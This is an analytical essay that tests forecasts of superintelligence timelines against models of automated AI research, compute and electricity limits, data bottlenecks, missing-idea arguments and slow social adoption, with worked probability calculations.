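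It is unclear how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, finds in its baseline estimate that labour replaces computing power fairly easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the same work suggests that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but nobody has shown that this works for most new ideas. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers another common formula, in which labour is a poor substitute for chips. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though that would still mean a year's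 progress in 12 days.

Companies are unlikely to keep their number of chips fixed for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. AI could also choose better experiments. AI Futures Project's model puts most weight on this skill, called research taste, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. In the model's fastest simulations, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling shorter than the last.

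A separate limit is the time each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for a different quantity, so the values aren't comparable.) Training a leading model can take three months or more, while the fourth doubling in the table's bottom row takes only two. Companies can improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch, so three months is a rough guide rather than a strict minimum. If superintelligence were four full training runs of that length beyond a SAR, the gap would be at least a year.

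In a July note, two METR researchers reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and chips and skills that don't transfer beyond AI research (METR, 2026). They found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. This seems right, but the literature is small. The economist Parker Whitfill co-wrote that note and three of the papers above, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

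### From AI research to everything else

Everything so far concerns how fast AI gets better at AI research, but superintelligence also requires excellence at law, medicine, business and all other cognitive work. Tadepalli argued that faster AI research is no evidence about the step from research skill to general skill (SAR to TED-AI). Tadepalli finds a bottleneck there plausible but has not tried to estimate its size. Even the AI Futures Project describes how its model handles this step as very rough. The model assumes that data improves at the same pace as algorithms, and Lifland moved his own dates later partly because data might not keep up.

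A shortage of data could make the gap long. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and coding, but it is much harder to use in biology. The usual reply is that better AI researchers would find ways to learn from less data. This is possible, since a surgeon becomes an expert after a few thousand operations and far less reading than any language model does. Kokotajlo names data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible weaknesses of current AI, but a superhuman AI researcher would be well placed to work on both.

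More efficient learning can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how an experienced negotiator judges the mood in a room. Companies would have to collect it, for example by having AI work alongside people. That needn't take very long, because thousands of AIs could collect it at once, just as following 10,000 patients for a year takes no longer than following one.

Slow feedback is therefore a bigger obstacle than a lack of examples. A company may need two years to learn whether its strategy worked, so an AI that needed five rounds of trial and error to master strategy would take ten years. Learning from fewer examples might cut the five rounds to two, but those would still take four years. AI can shorten this by studying past decisions whose results are already known, as long as it doesn't see the results first. TED-AI also only has to match top experts, who learned from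 the same slow feedback. Becoming much better than them is harder, because there may be few records of anyone doing the job that well.

Other work is hard to check no matter how long one waits. METR found that models still do poorly at some tasks that depend on judgement. But anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 already expects AI to master one such task, choosing good experiments. That task may be one of the easier ones, because AI researchers often find out within days whether an idea worked, while judges and diplomats rarely do.

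Physical experiments are the hardest to speed up. Four six-month studies, each designed around the results of the last, take two years however clever the biologist is. Better researchers might need only two of the studies or replace some with simulations, but cells still grow at the same speed. This mostly delays what superintelligence achieves. A system that learns more from each study than the best human biologists do already meets the definition in biology, even if its first drug is years away. Superintelligence itself arrives later only if AI has to run such studies to acquire that skill.

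These obstacles make a gap of several years between SAR and TED-AI quite plausible. The gap would last decades only if AI needed many rounds of slow feedback in fields where past records help little, and a SAR made little progress on learning from less data. Either condition could hold, but a forecaster who relies on them should name the fields and say how long each round takes.

### Same date for AGI, different futures

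Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that disagreement about AI timelines has largely shifted from when AGI will arrive to what will happen afterward. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

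On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then takes months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI's extreme risks expect neither, and instead think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

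A rough calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028. On the fast view, progress then runs at 100 times the old pace after a year's delay. On the slow view it runs at 10 times the old pace, and on the third view at 1.5 times, both without a delay. A century's worth of progress at the old pace would be complete by about 2030 on the fast view, 2038 on the slow view and 2095 on the third. These speeds are illustrative, but they show how people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree by decades about when the world changes.

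The length of the gap also depends on how AGI is defined. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which makes their gap to superintelligence look longer. Someone who expects a mild AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2035 may agree completely with someone who expects a stricter AGI in 2033 and superintelligence in 2035.

### Adding the gap to a date

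Adding a median gap to a median date can give the wrong answer. For illustration, suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2032 and 30% in 2040. The same forecaster gives the gap a 30% chance of lasting one year, 30% of lasting three and 40% of lasting ten. The medians are 2032 and three years, which add up to 2035. But superintelligence arrives by 2035 only if human-level AI comes in 2028 or 2032 and the gap is three years or less:

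(0.4 + 0.3) × (0.3 + 0.3) = 42%

The chance doesn't pass 50% until 2038, when the combination of human-level AI in 2028 and a ten-year gap brings it to 58%.

This calculation assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. But human-level AI in 2028 would probably mean that automated research was already working well, which would make a short gap more likely. If the forecaster raises the chance of a one-year gap after 2028 from 30% to 50%, and lowers the chance of a ten-year gap from 40% to 20%, the median for superintelligence moves earlier, to 2035. The chance of superintelligence by 2031 rises from 24% to 32%.

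## Testing forecasts of less than twenty years

A forecast of superintelligence within about five years is right only if companies automate AI research soon and AI's ability in other fields follows quickly. A forecast of five to twenty years can allow for a bottleneck or two, but the forecaster has to say which ones and how long they will last.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed of the early forecasts is the one that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026, with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. They relied partly on the AI Futures Model, which simulates research at a leading AI company. AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages:

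1. AI takes over all of the company's coding. The original version extended METR's task time horizon to a length that the authors guessed would be enough. It then adjusted the date, because growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research, and each doubling of task length may come sooner than the last.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. This stage ends with a SAR.
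3. AI improves itself, passing TED-AI and then superintelligence. In some runs this takes months. In others the process fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

In August the group added two more ways to date the first stage, one based on revenue and one on coding speed. The simplest version of the coding-speed method uses three numbers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could replace the whole coding staff once the speed-up reached 20. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give November 2027, and one of seven months would give February 2029.

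The full model is much more complicated, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. One of them controls whether doublings of task length get easier, and changing it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

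Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts reflected this uncertainty. Kokotajlo gave automated coding a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates were January 2030 and October 2070. Three months later, Lifland thought a SAR, which must do all the coding and choose the experiments, would probably arrive in 2027.

### The simple extrapolations

Because the model had just been surprised, Lifland and colleagues set simpler methods beside it.

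| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing boost to software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's small model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
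| The full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods start from Anthropic's figures or its staff's impressions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether they can.

Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through 1% and 26% reaches 50% in October 2026 and 99% around June 2027.

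But a task that AI leads still needs a person. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so he thinks even automating the tasks completely would cause no sudden jump. As a precedent, many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still employ engineers and ship products only moderately faster.

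The precedent is a good reason to doubt that an AI that reached 99% on this chart would be a SAR. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can also do the work between tasks. A SAR can do that work by definition, so a chart of separate tasks can't show how close a SAR is.

### The filter and the miss

The February 2027 date comes from running the model many times with different inputs, keeping only the runs in which AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and looking at when a SAR arrived in those runs. The 1.7 figure came from METR's assessment. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs reached that speed by then.

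Filtering keeps the model and assumes that the world is following one of its rare fast runs. If the model is wrong, those runs are a poor guide. If part of the speed-up came from Anthropic moving chips to experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the chips would give a single boost, but the filtered model would treat it as rapidly improving AI and project the improvement forward. The filtered forecast could instead be too late if today's AI helps researchers more than the model allows, because the next stages may then also come sooner than predicted.

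In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. In early results from one test of research taste, which used questions with checkable answers, an Anthropic model did as well as human experts. But models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. The surviving runs therefore probably overstate AI's present judgement on open-ended research, and February 2027 is probably too early.

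Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026, makes the filtered dates later. Even so, going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold. If it grew that much again by May 2027, AI would be progressing about 3.5 times as fast as it otherwise would. METR or another evaluator could test this well before the end of the year.

The group's other check on its dates points to slower progress. In its 2025 scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in chips and staff slows. Yet the scenario doesn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 until about April 2027. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that a public curve supports METR's estimate of faster benchmark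 progress, but that there is much less public evidence for the 1.7 figure. The direct measurements deserve more weight, and they suggest a date somewhat after 2027.

The miss is good evidence that the August dates were too late, or at least stated too confidently. It is only weak evidence for any particular new date, because the cause of the miss has not been established.

### TED-AI before 2028

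Davidson's is the only simple extrapolation that goes beyond a SAR. The forecast for TED-AI therefore relies on the third stage of the model, which converts research skill into general ability very roughly.

It also leaves little time. Suppose that a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and is equally likely to arrive in any month. If it does arrive, AI has an average of six months left in the year to go from being the best researcher to matching the best lawyers, doctors and executives. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 35% chance overall must think that, if a SAR arrives, AI has a 58% chance (0.35 / 0.6) of doing this by the end of the year. A 65% chance is impossible on these numbers unless TED-AI can arrive without a SAR. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, told Patel that full automation of AI research in 2027 was only slightly more likely than not, so the top of the range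 is hard to reconcile even with his views.

A SAR in 2027 is ambitious but plausible, because coding, research taste and the pace of progress have all improved quickly. The upper half of the range for TED-AI is too high. A probability above 50% assumes that general ability would normally follow a SAR within months, and nobody has evidence for that. Even 35% looks high, though it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility.

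If the forecast is right, clear signs should appear by the end of 2027. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person about 500 hours by then, and a SAR should do better than the trend. METR's staff should want to use evaluations that AI designs. The highest level on Anthropic's chart should be well above 0%, and removing the human researchers should hardly slow a project down. Impressive results in mathematics alone would not be enough evidence, since AI already produces those.

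The forecasters want companies to pause or slow down. If companies do, events in 2027 will not test the forecast, and readers would have to judge it by the progress made before the slowdown.

### What superintelligence by 2030 requires

A deadline of 2030 allows more time for each step. Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by then. (Patel calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI.) For superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2030 through automated research, four things have to happen:

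- companies automate AI research, probably by 2029;
- the gains compound instead of fizzling out;
- the resulting skill carries over to other cognitive work;
- nothing interrupts the supply of chips, power and money, or development itself.

For the first condition, Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Mathematicians care about new concepts, not just settling lists of conjectures, but an AI company mostly wants methods that produce better models. Working through thousands of well-defined ideas is therefore worth more to the company than to the mathematician. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

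The comparison with mathematics leaves out how much computing it takes to check an idea. A computer can verify a proof with little computing, while testing an idea for training may occupy thousands of chips for days. Persistence helps less when each attempt takes that much computing. Patel also quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions, and answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That is a fair reply about solving problems that people have already posed, but a SAR also has to decide which problems to pose.

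Evidence on the second condition is balanced, since estimates of the returns to research fall both above and below the level at which progress would speed itself up. The third condition has the least support, though AI's gains on freelance projects are some evidence for it.

In the fourth forecast, made in March 2025, Todd expected the four main drivers of progress to keep working through 2028: initial training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time, and software that lets models act as agents. None had failed by October 2026. But Nardo argues that politics and the economy, which are harder to forecast, increasingly shape how AI develops.

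With illustrative chances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, superintelligence arrives by this route with a probability of

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14%

If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 41%. Someone can therefore think each condition likely and still doubt that all four will hold. For the combined chance to reach 50%, the four chances have to average about 84%.

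Breaking a forecast into steps can also make the answer too low, because people often estimate the chance of each step on its own when they should assume that the earlier steps have happened. The conditions here are linked. For instance, an AI that learned well from a few examples would make better research decisions and master other fields sooner. If each of the four conditions has a 60% chance on its own, treating them as independent gives a 13% chance that all of them hold. If the last three each rise to 90% once the earlier ones hold, that chance is 44%.

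A chain also counts only one route. Superintelligence might arrive without a self-sustaining loop, because companies kept adding chips and people kept having ideas. If the chain has a 14% chance and there is a 10% chance of getting there some other way when it fails, the total is 23%:

0.14 + 0.86 × 0.10 = 23%

The same addition raises 41% to 47%.

These numbers are rough, but they rule out some positions. A forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2030 a probability below 5% has to give the four conditions an average of less than 47% each and assume that there is no other route. That is difficult to justify when AI already does so much of the coding and appears to be speeding up research. A probability well above 50% requires near certainty about several steps for which the evidence is thin. Superintelligence by 2030 is therefore plausible, but a forecast that treats it as nearly certain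 is too ambitious.

A forecaster who gave a high probability to superintelligence by the end of 2030 should be able to point by then to AI that beats the best people by a wide margin in fields such as law, medicine and business strategy, in comparisons where experts judge the whole result. If a SAR has existed for two years by then and AI still trails the best experts in many fields, the third condition will have failed, and forecasters should lengthen their estimates of the gap.

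### Erdil's case for 2040

Erdil puts the median for full automation at 2040. His fullest defence of a late date, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), gives a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work and a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

His first argument is about revenue. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

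A modest slowdown in growth makes a large difference. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven doublings take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, the path Erdil finds most plausible, they take 26 years. If it halves each time, as it does when revenue grows in a straight line, they take 127 years.

The answer also depends on whose revenue the forecaster extrapolates. The AI Futures Project used the leading AI companies' combined revenue, starting from about $20 billion a year in December 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, the companies would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in late 2030. The group gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier technology boom levelled off.

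Revenue is a better guide to when AI will do most remote work than to when superintelligence will exist. A company could build a superintelligence before selling much of its work, and might decide not to sell any.

Erdil's second argument is that automating AI research first would not shorten the timeline much. He thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much sooner. Even a vast number of automated researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments and of real-world data. He adds that many important software improvements work only on very large systems, so software progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

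Kokotajlo replies on Patel's podcast that companies are already close to automating the whole research process, and that the shortage of data will matter much less once they do. He also notes, in the AI Futures Project's account of its model, that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years.

That record should make anyone cautious about calling a barrier permanent. But companies overcame those limitations while multiplying their spending on chips many times over. Erdil asks what happens when chips are fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, which did not happen in the past decade.

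Since 2025, AI has advanced faster in coding and mathematics than almost anywhere else, which weakens the claim that research is no easier to automate than other remote work. In 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in chips. He now gives a 10% to 20% chance of a similar event within three years. At 15%, the chance per year is about five times as high as before. His median has moved about five years earlier in nineteen months, although the two forecasts describe the event slightly differently.

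### How many chips automation would take

Erdil also doubts that there will be enough computing power for AI to replace all remote workers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at longer research tasks. He infers that AI will have little advantage over people in the last jobs it automates. It would then need at least as much computing power as the brains now doing that work.

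He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes about 8 × 10²⁴ for everyone alive. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equal to four million brains. Twenty years later, spending $10 trillion a year might buy 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times the total for humanity.

Electricity limits how soon that could happen. A leading 2024 chip did about as many operations per second as Erdil estimates a brain does, but it used roughly a kilowatt, including cooling, while a brain uses 20 watts. The next table compares the power required with the world's current electricity output of about 3.5 terawatts, assuming for illustration that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

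| Yearly growth in AI computing power | Matches all human brains | Electricity, as a share of today's output | Reaches 10²⁶ | Electricity, as a share of today's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | End of 2032 | 16% | Mid-2035 | 81% |
| 2-fold | End of 2035 | 6% | Mid-2039 | 21% |
| 1.5-fold | Late 2043 | 0.4% | End of 2049 | 0.6% |

The fastest path to 10²⁶ would take most of the electricity the world now generates, so it is very unlikely. Doubling every year would reach 10²⁶ in about 2040 and take around a fifth of the world's current electricity, which would require an enormous but perhaps not impossible amount of construction. Erdil's date is therefore reasonable under his assumptions, and even somewhat optimistic.

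Those assumptions concern replacing a workforce. A shortage of chips can delay full automation by a decade without delaying the first superintelligence, which could exist in one data centre. By Erdil's estimate, the chips of 2024 already matched millions of brains. Around 2000, according to the AI Futures Project, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with a single brain and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

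### If growth slows after 2030

Chips still matter for research, because companies use them to train models and test ideas. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, one of Erdil's colleagues expected computing power to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. Repeating that in the 2030s would be much harder. If annual spending stayed flat and computing power per dollar grew by 40% a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take 27 years.

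Higher spending can't make up the difference for long. If chips provide 40% more computing power per dollar each year, a company that wants 2.6 times as much computing power each year has to spend 1.9 times as much. At that rate, a budget of $10 billion grows to about $400 billion after six years. Only a company with enormous revenue or very patient investors could keep increasing its spending after that.

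METR's simple model includes such a slowdown. In the model, computing power for AI grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and then its yearly growth falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of researchers at the leading companies doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

The model treats each research task as either automated or not, and assumes that the tasks people still do limit the speed of the work. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so it is twice as fast at 50% and 100 times as fast at 99%. The fraction rises with effective computing power, which is chips multiplied by software efficiency. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research tasks in 2032, without the better-than-human research taste that produces the AI Futures Model's early dates.

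The middle of METR's range for how quickly automation rises with capability implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes roughly a 490,000-fold increase in effective computing power. The next table shows how long that increase would take at different growth rates, leaving out any speed-up from automation itself.

| Chips per year | Software efficiency per year | Time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
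| 2.6-fold | 5-fold | 5.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 6.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 9.9 years |

Slower growth in chips alone causes a delay of less than a year and a half. If software also slows because researchers can't run enough experiments, as Erdil expects, the delay is nearly five years. A delay that long could move a forecast from the early 2030s to the later 2030s, but not past mid-century.

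METR's researcher concluded that any reasonable model will put a SAR before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong for about fifteen hours' work with inputs that were mostly educated guesses. Nobody can test the model on earlier years either, because AI automated so little research before 2025. But other models give similar dates. Epoch AI's GATE, which also tracks AI's effects on the economy, gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings. An older model by Davidson originally gave 2040, but with updated figures for chips and software it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

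None of these dates is for superintelligence, so a forecaster has to add months or years to them. That makes medians in the early or middle 2030s the easiest to defend in this band. They allow for several years of delay in automating research or in applying the skill to other fields, and they don't depend on a breakthrough in the next twelve months.

Erdil's 2040 forecast for full automation is reasonably cautious, because he names the obstacles and gives figures for several of them. The same date would be harder to defend as a median for superintelligence, because limits on chips and data would have to hold back research for most of the 2030s. Erdil doesn't treat those limits as certain, since he gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

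If 2040 is about right, AI at the end of 2027 might beat any video game and fold laundry, as Erdil predicts, but human researchers should still choose the important experiments, and progress should run at no more than two or three times its old pace. By the end of 2030, chip revenue growth should have slowed clearly. On the illustrative path above, revenue would be about 11 times its level at the end of 2024, compared with 64 times if it had doubled every year. Erdil wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. If revenue is still doubling every year in 2030 and AI is taking over most remote work, 2040 will look too late.

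## Testing forecasts of several decades

A forecaster who puts superintelligence in the late 2040s or beyond has to explain what will hold AI back for more than twenty years. A chip shortage is unlikely to be enough, because in METR's simple model, slower growth in chips and software would delay the automation of AI research by only about five years. Supporters of late dates more often argue that current methods lack something essential, that society takes decades to absorb a new technology, or that governments will restrain AI companies.

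### A missing idea

凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports an October 2026 talk in Seoul in which Yann LeCun explained why he expects the next breakthrough to come from something other than language models. He accepts that they do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says that most events in the physical world are much harder to predict. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions. LeCun wants *world models*, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of their own actions. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build them at a startup, AMI, and regards language models as a dead end.

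Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, thinks a different piece is missing. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), he argued for combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules and logic. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that pure scaling (bigger models and more data) had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment.

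Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) lists the main gaps the panel identified: long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events, and causal reasoning.

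The survey question was whether scaling would be enough, not how long it would take to find whatever else is needed. LeCun is trying to build the missing part now, which would make little sense if he thought it was forty years away.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Some of LeCun's and Marcus's past claims are specific enough to check. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within little more than a year, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. Marcus wrote in July 2024 that generative AI would "soon flame out". By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics,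 and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus did better at predicting which fields would benefit most. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he notes his 2024 prediction that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. The proof depended on Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in Lean over several years. Biology and business have no comparable language or library.

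| Claim | Result so far |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: text alone will never teach a model that objects move with the table | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2024: generative AI will soon flame out | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2024: AI's future lies in combining neural networks with explicit logic | Partly right: Lean supplied the logic for the Riemann proof |
| Marcus, 2024: checkable methods will help mathematics most | Right |
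| Marcus, on Schmidt's 2025 forecast: AI's progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2026: language models will not lead to an understanding of the physical world | Open |

Both men have been better at identifying where AI is weak than at judging how long the weakness will last. Marcus's success with explicit logic counts against late dates, because if AI was missing explicit logic, companies added it for mathematics within a few years by connecting a language model to an existing proof checker.

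AI researchers in general also expected AI's limits in mathematics to last much longer than they did. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Two months later, many people still expected the next such problem to take years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest asking whether a proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, the night before news of one broke.

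### How long a missing idea would take

The gaps in the AAAI report allow a rough estimate. Suppose that researchers have to close all four, work on them at the same time, and have an even chance of closing each one within five years. If progress on each is independent and the yearly chance is constant, the chance that all four are closed after *t* years is

(1 − 2^(−*t*/5))⁴

This reaches 50% after about 13 years, in early 2040. The median would fall at the end of 2050 if the median time to close each gap were nine years, or if researchers had to close the gaps one after another and each took six years.

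Nine years per gap is possible, but recent progress suggests a shorter time. AI has improved a lot at long-term planning since the survey, judging by the growth in METR's task time horizon. Continuous learning has improved much less.

An idea in AI can take decades to produce results. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986, but such networks didn't clearly beat other methods at recognising images until 2012. Much of that delay came from a lack of chips and data. Today's researchers have far more of both, so they should be able to show sooner that a good idea works. But coming up with a new idea could still take decades.

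Current AI may also help researchers find the ideas it lacks. LeCun concedes that language models are good at coding and mathematics, which make up much of AI research. They could therefore test many more designs for world models or continuous learning, even if the designs that work are not language models. The counterargument is that AI is still poor at deciding what to try. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a series of AI-assisted results over ten days in November, including the Riemann proof, but notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If that remains true, AI will shorten the search for a missing idea by less than its results in mathematics suggest.

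The missing-idea argument justifies a substantial chance that superintelligence is more than fifteen years away. A forecaster whose median is 2050 also needs a reason to think the search for the missing idea will be slow.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital that uses it has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

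Electrification shows why the last stage is slow. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. They gained more after rebuilding the factory floor around many small motors. You On AI's *AI as Normal Technology* adds that supply chains and the labour market had to change at the same time. Kapoor similarly says in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that AI often assists workers instead of replacing them.

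Recent evidence only partly fits this picture, because people have started using AI faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that it actually assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. The effects on employment and on the size of the economy have been small, as most forecasters predicted, so the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor think takes decades has barely begun.

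Even if they are right, that is weak evidence about when somebody will first build superintelligence. An AI company can train a better model next month even if a hospital takes twenty years to reorganise. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself imagines AI that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions. An AI that good at running companies would meet a large part of the definition of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). A reader could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of society and still expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

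Slow adoption could delay advances in capability by leaving AI companies without enough revenue to buy chips. That would matter a great deal, but revenue has so far grown faster than expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test with news about particular models. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) told new converts that the thesis had never depended on one release. By the same reasoning, one impressive proof doesn't refute it. This is reasonable for a theory about decades of social change, but it makes the theory a poor basis for predicting when a capability will arrive.

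### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether superintelligence is a useful concept. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have improved. A person with modern technology can do things that would have seemed superhuman a thousand years ago, and people will also have AI as a tool. On this view, a very capable AI need not be more powerful than people who use AI.

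This is a good objection to the assumption that a superintelligence would automatically take control, but it doesn't affect the date, because superintelligence is defined only by capability.

Their other argument affects the definition more directly. They expect few cognitive tasks to be like chess, where machines can far outperform people. Much of an election's outcome, for example, depends on chance, and they think trained people can already forecast elections with close to the best possible accuracy.

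Suppose the best doctors correctly diagnose 90% of a set of hard cases and the median doctor 70%. Under the AI Futures Project's twice-the-margin definition of "much better", a superintelligence would have to beat the best doctors by 40 percentage points and get 130% right, which is impossible. The definition works only if the comparison includes speed, cost or cases that no doctor can solve.

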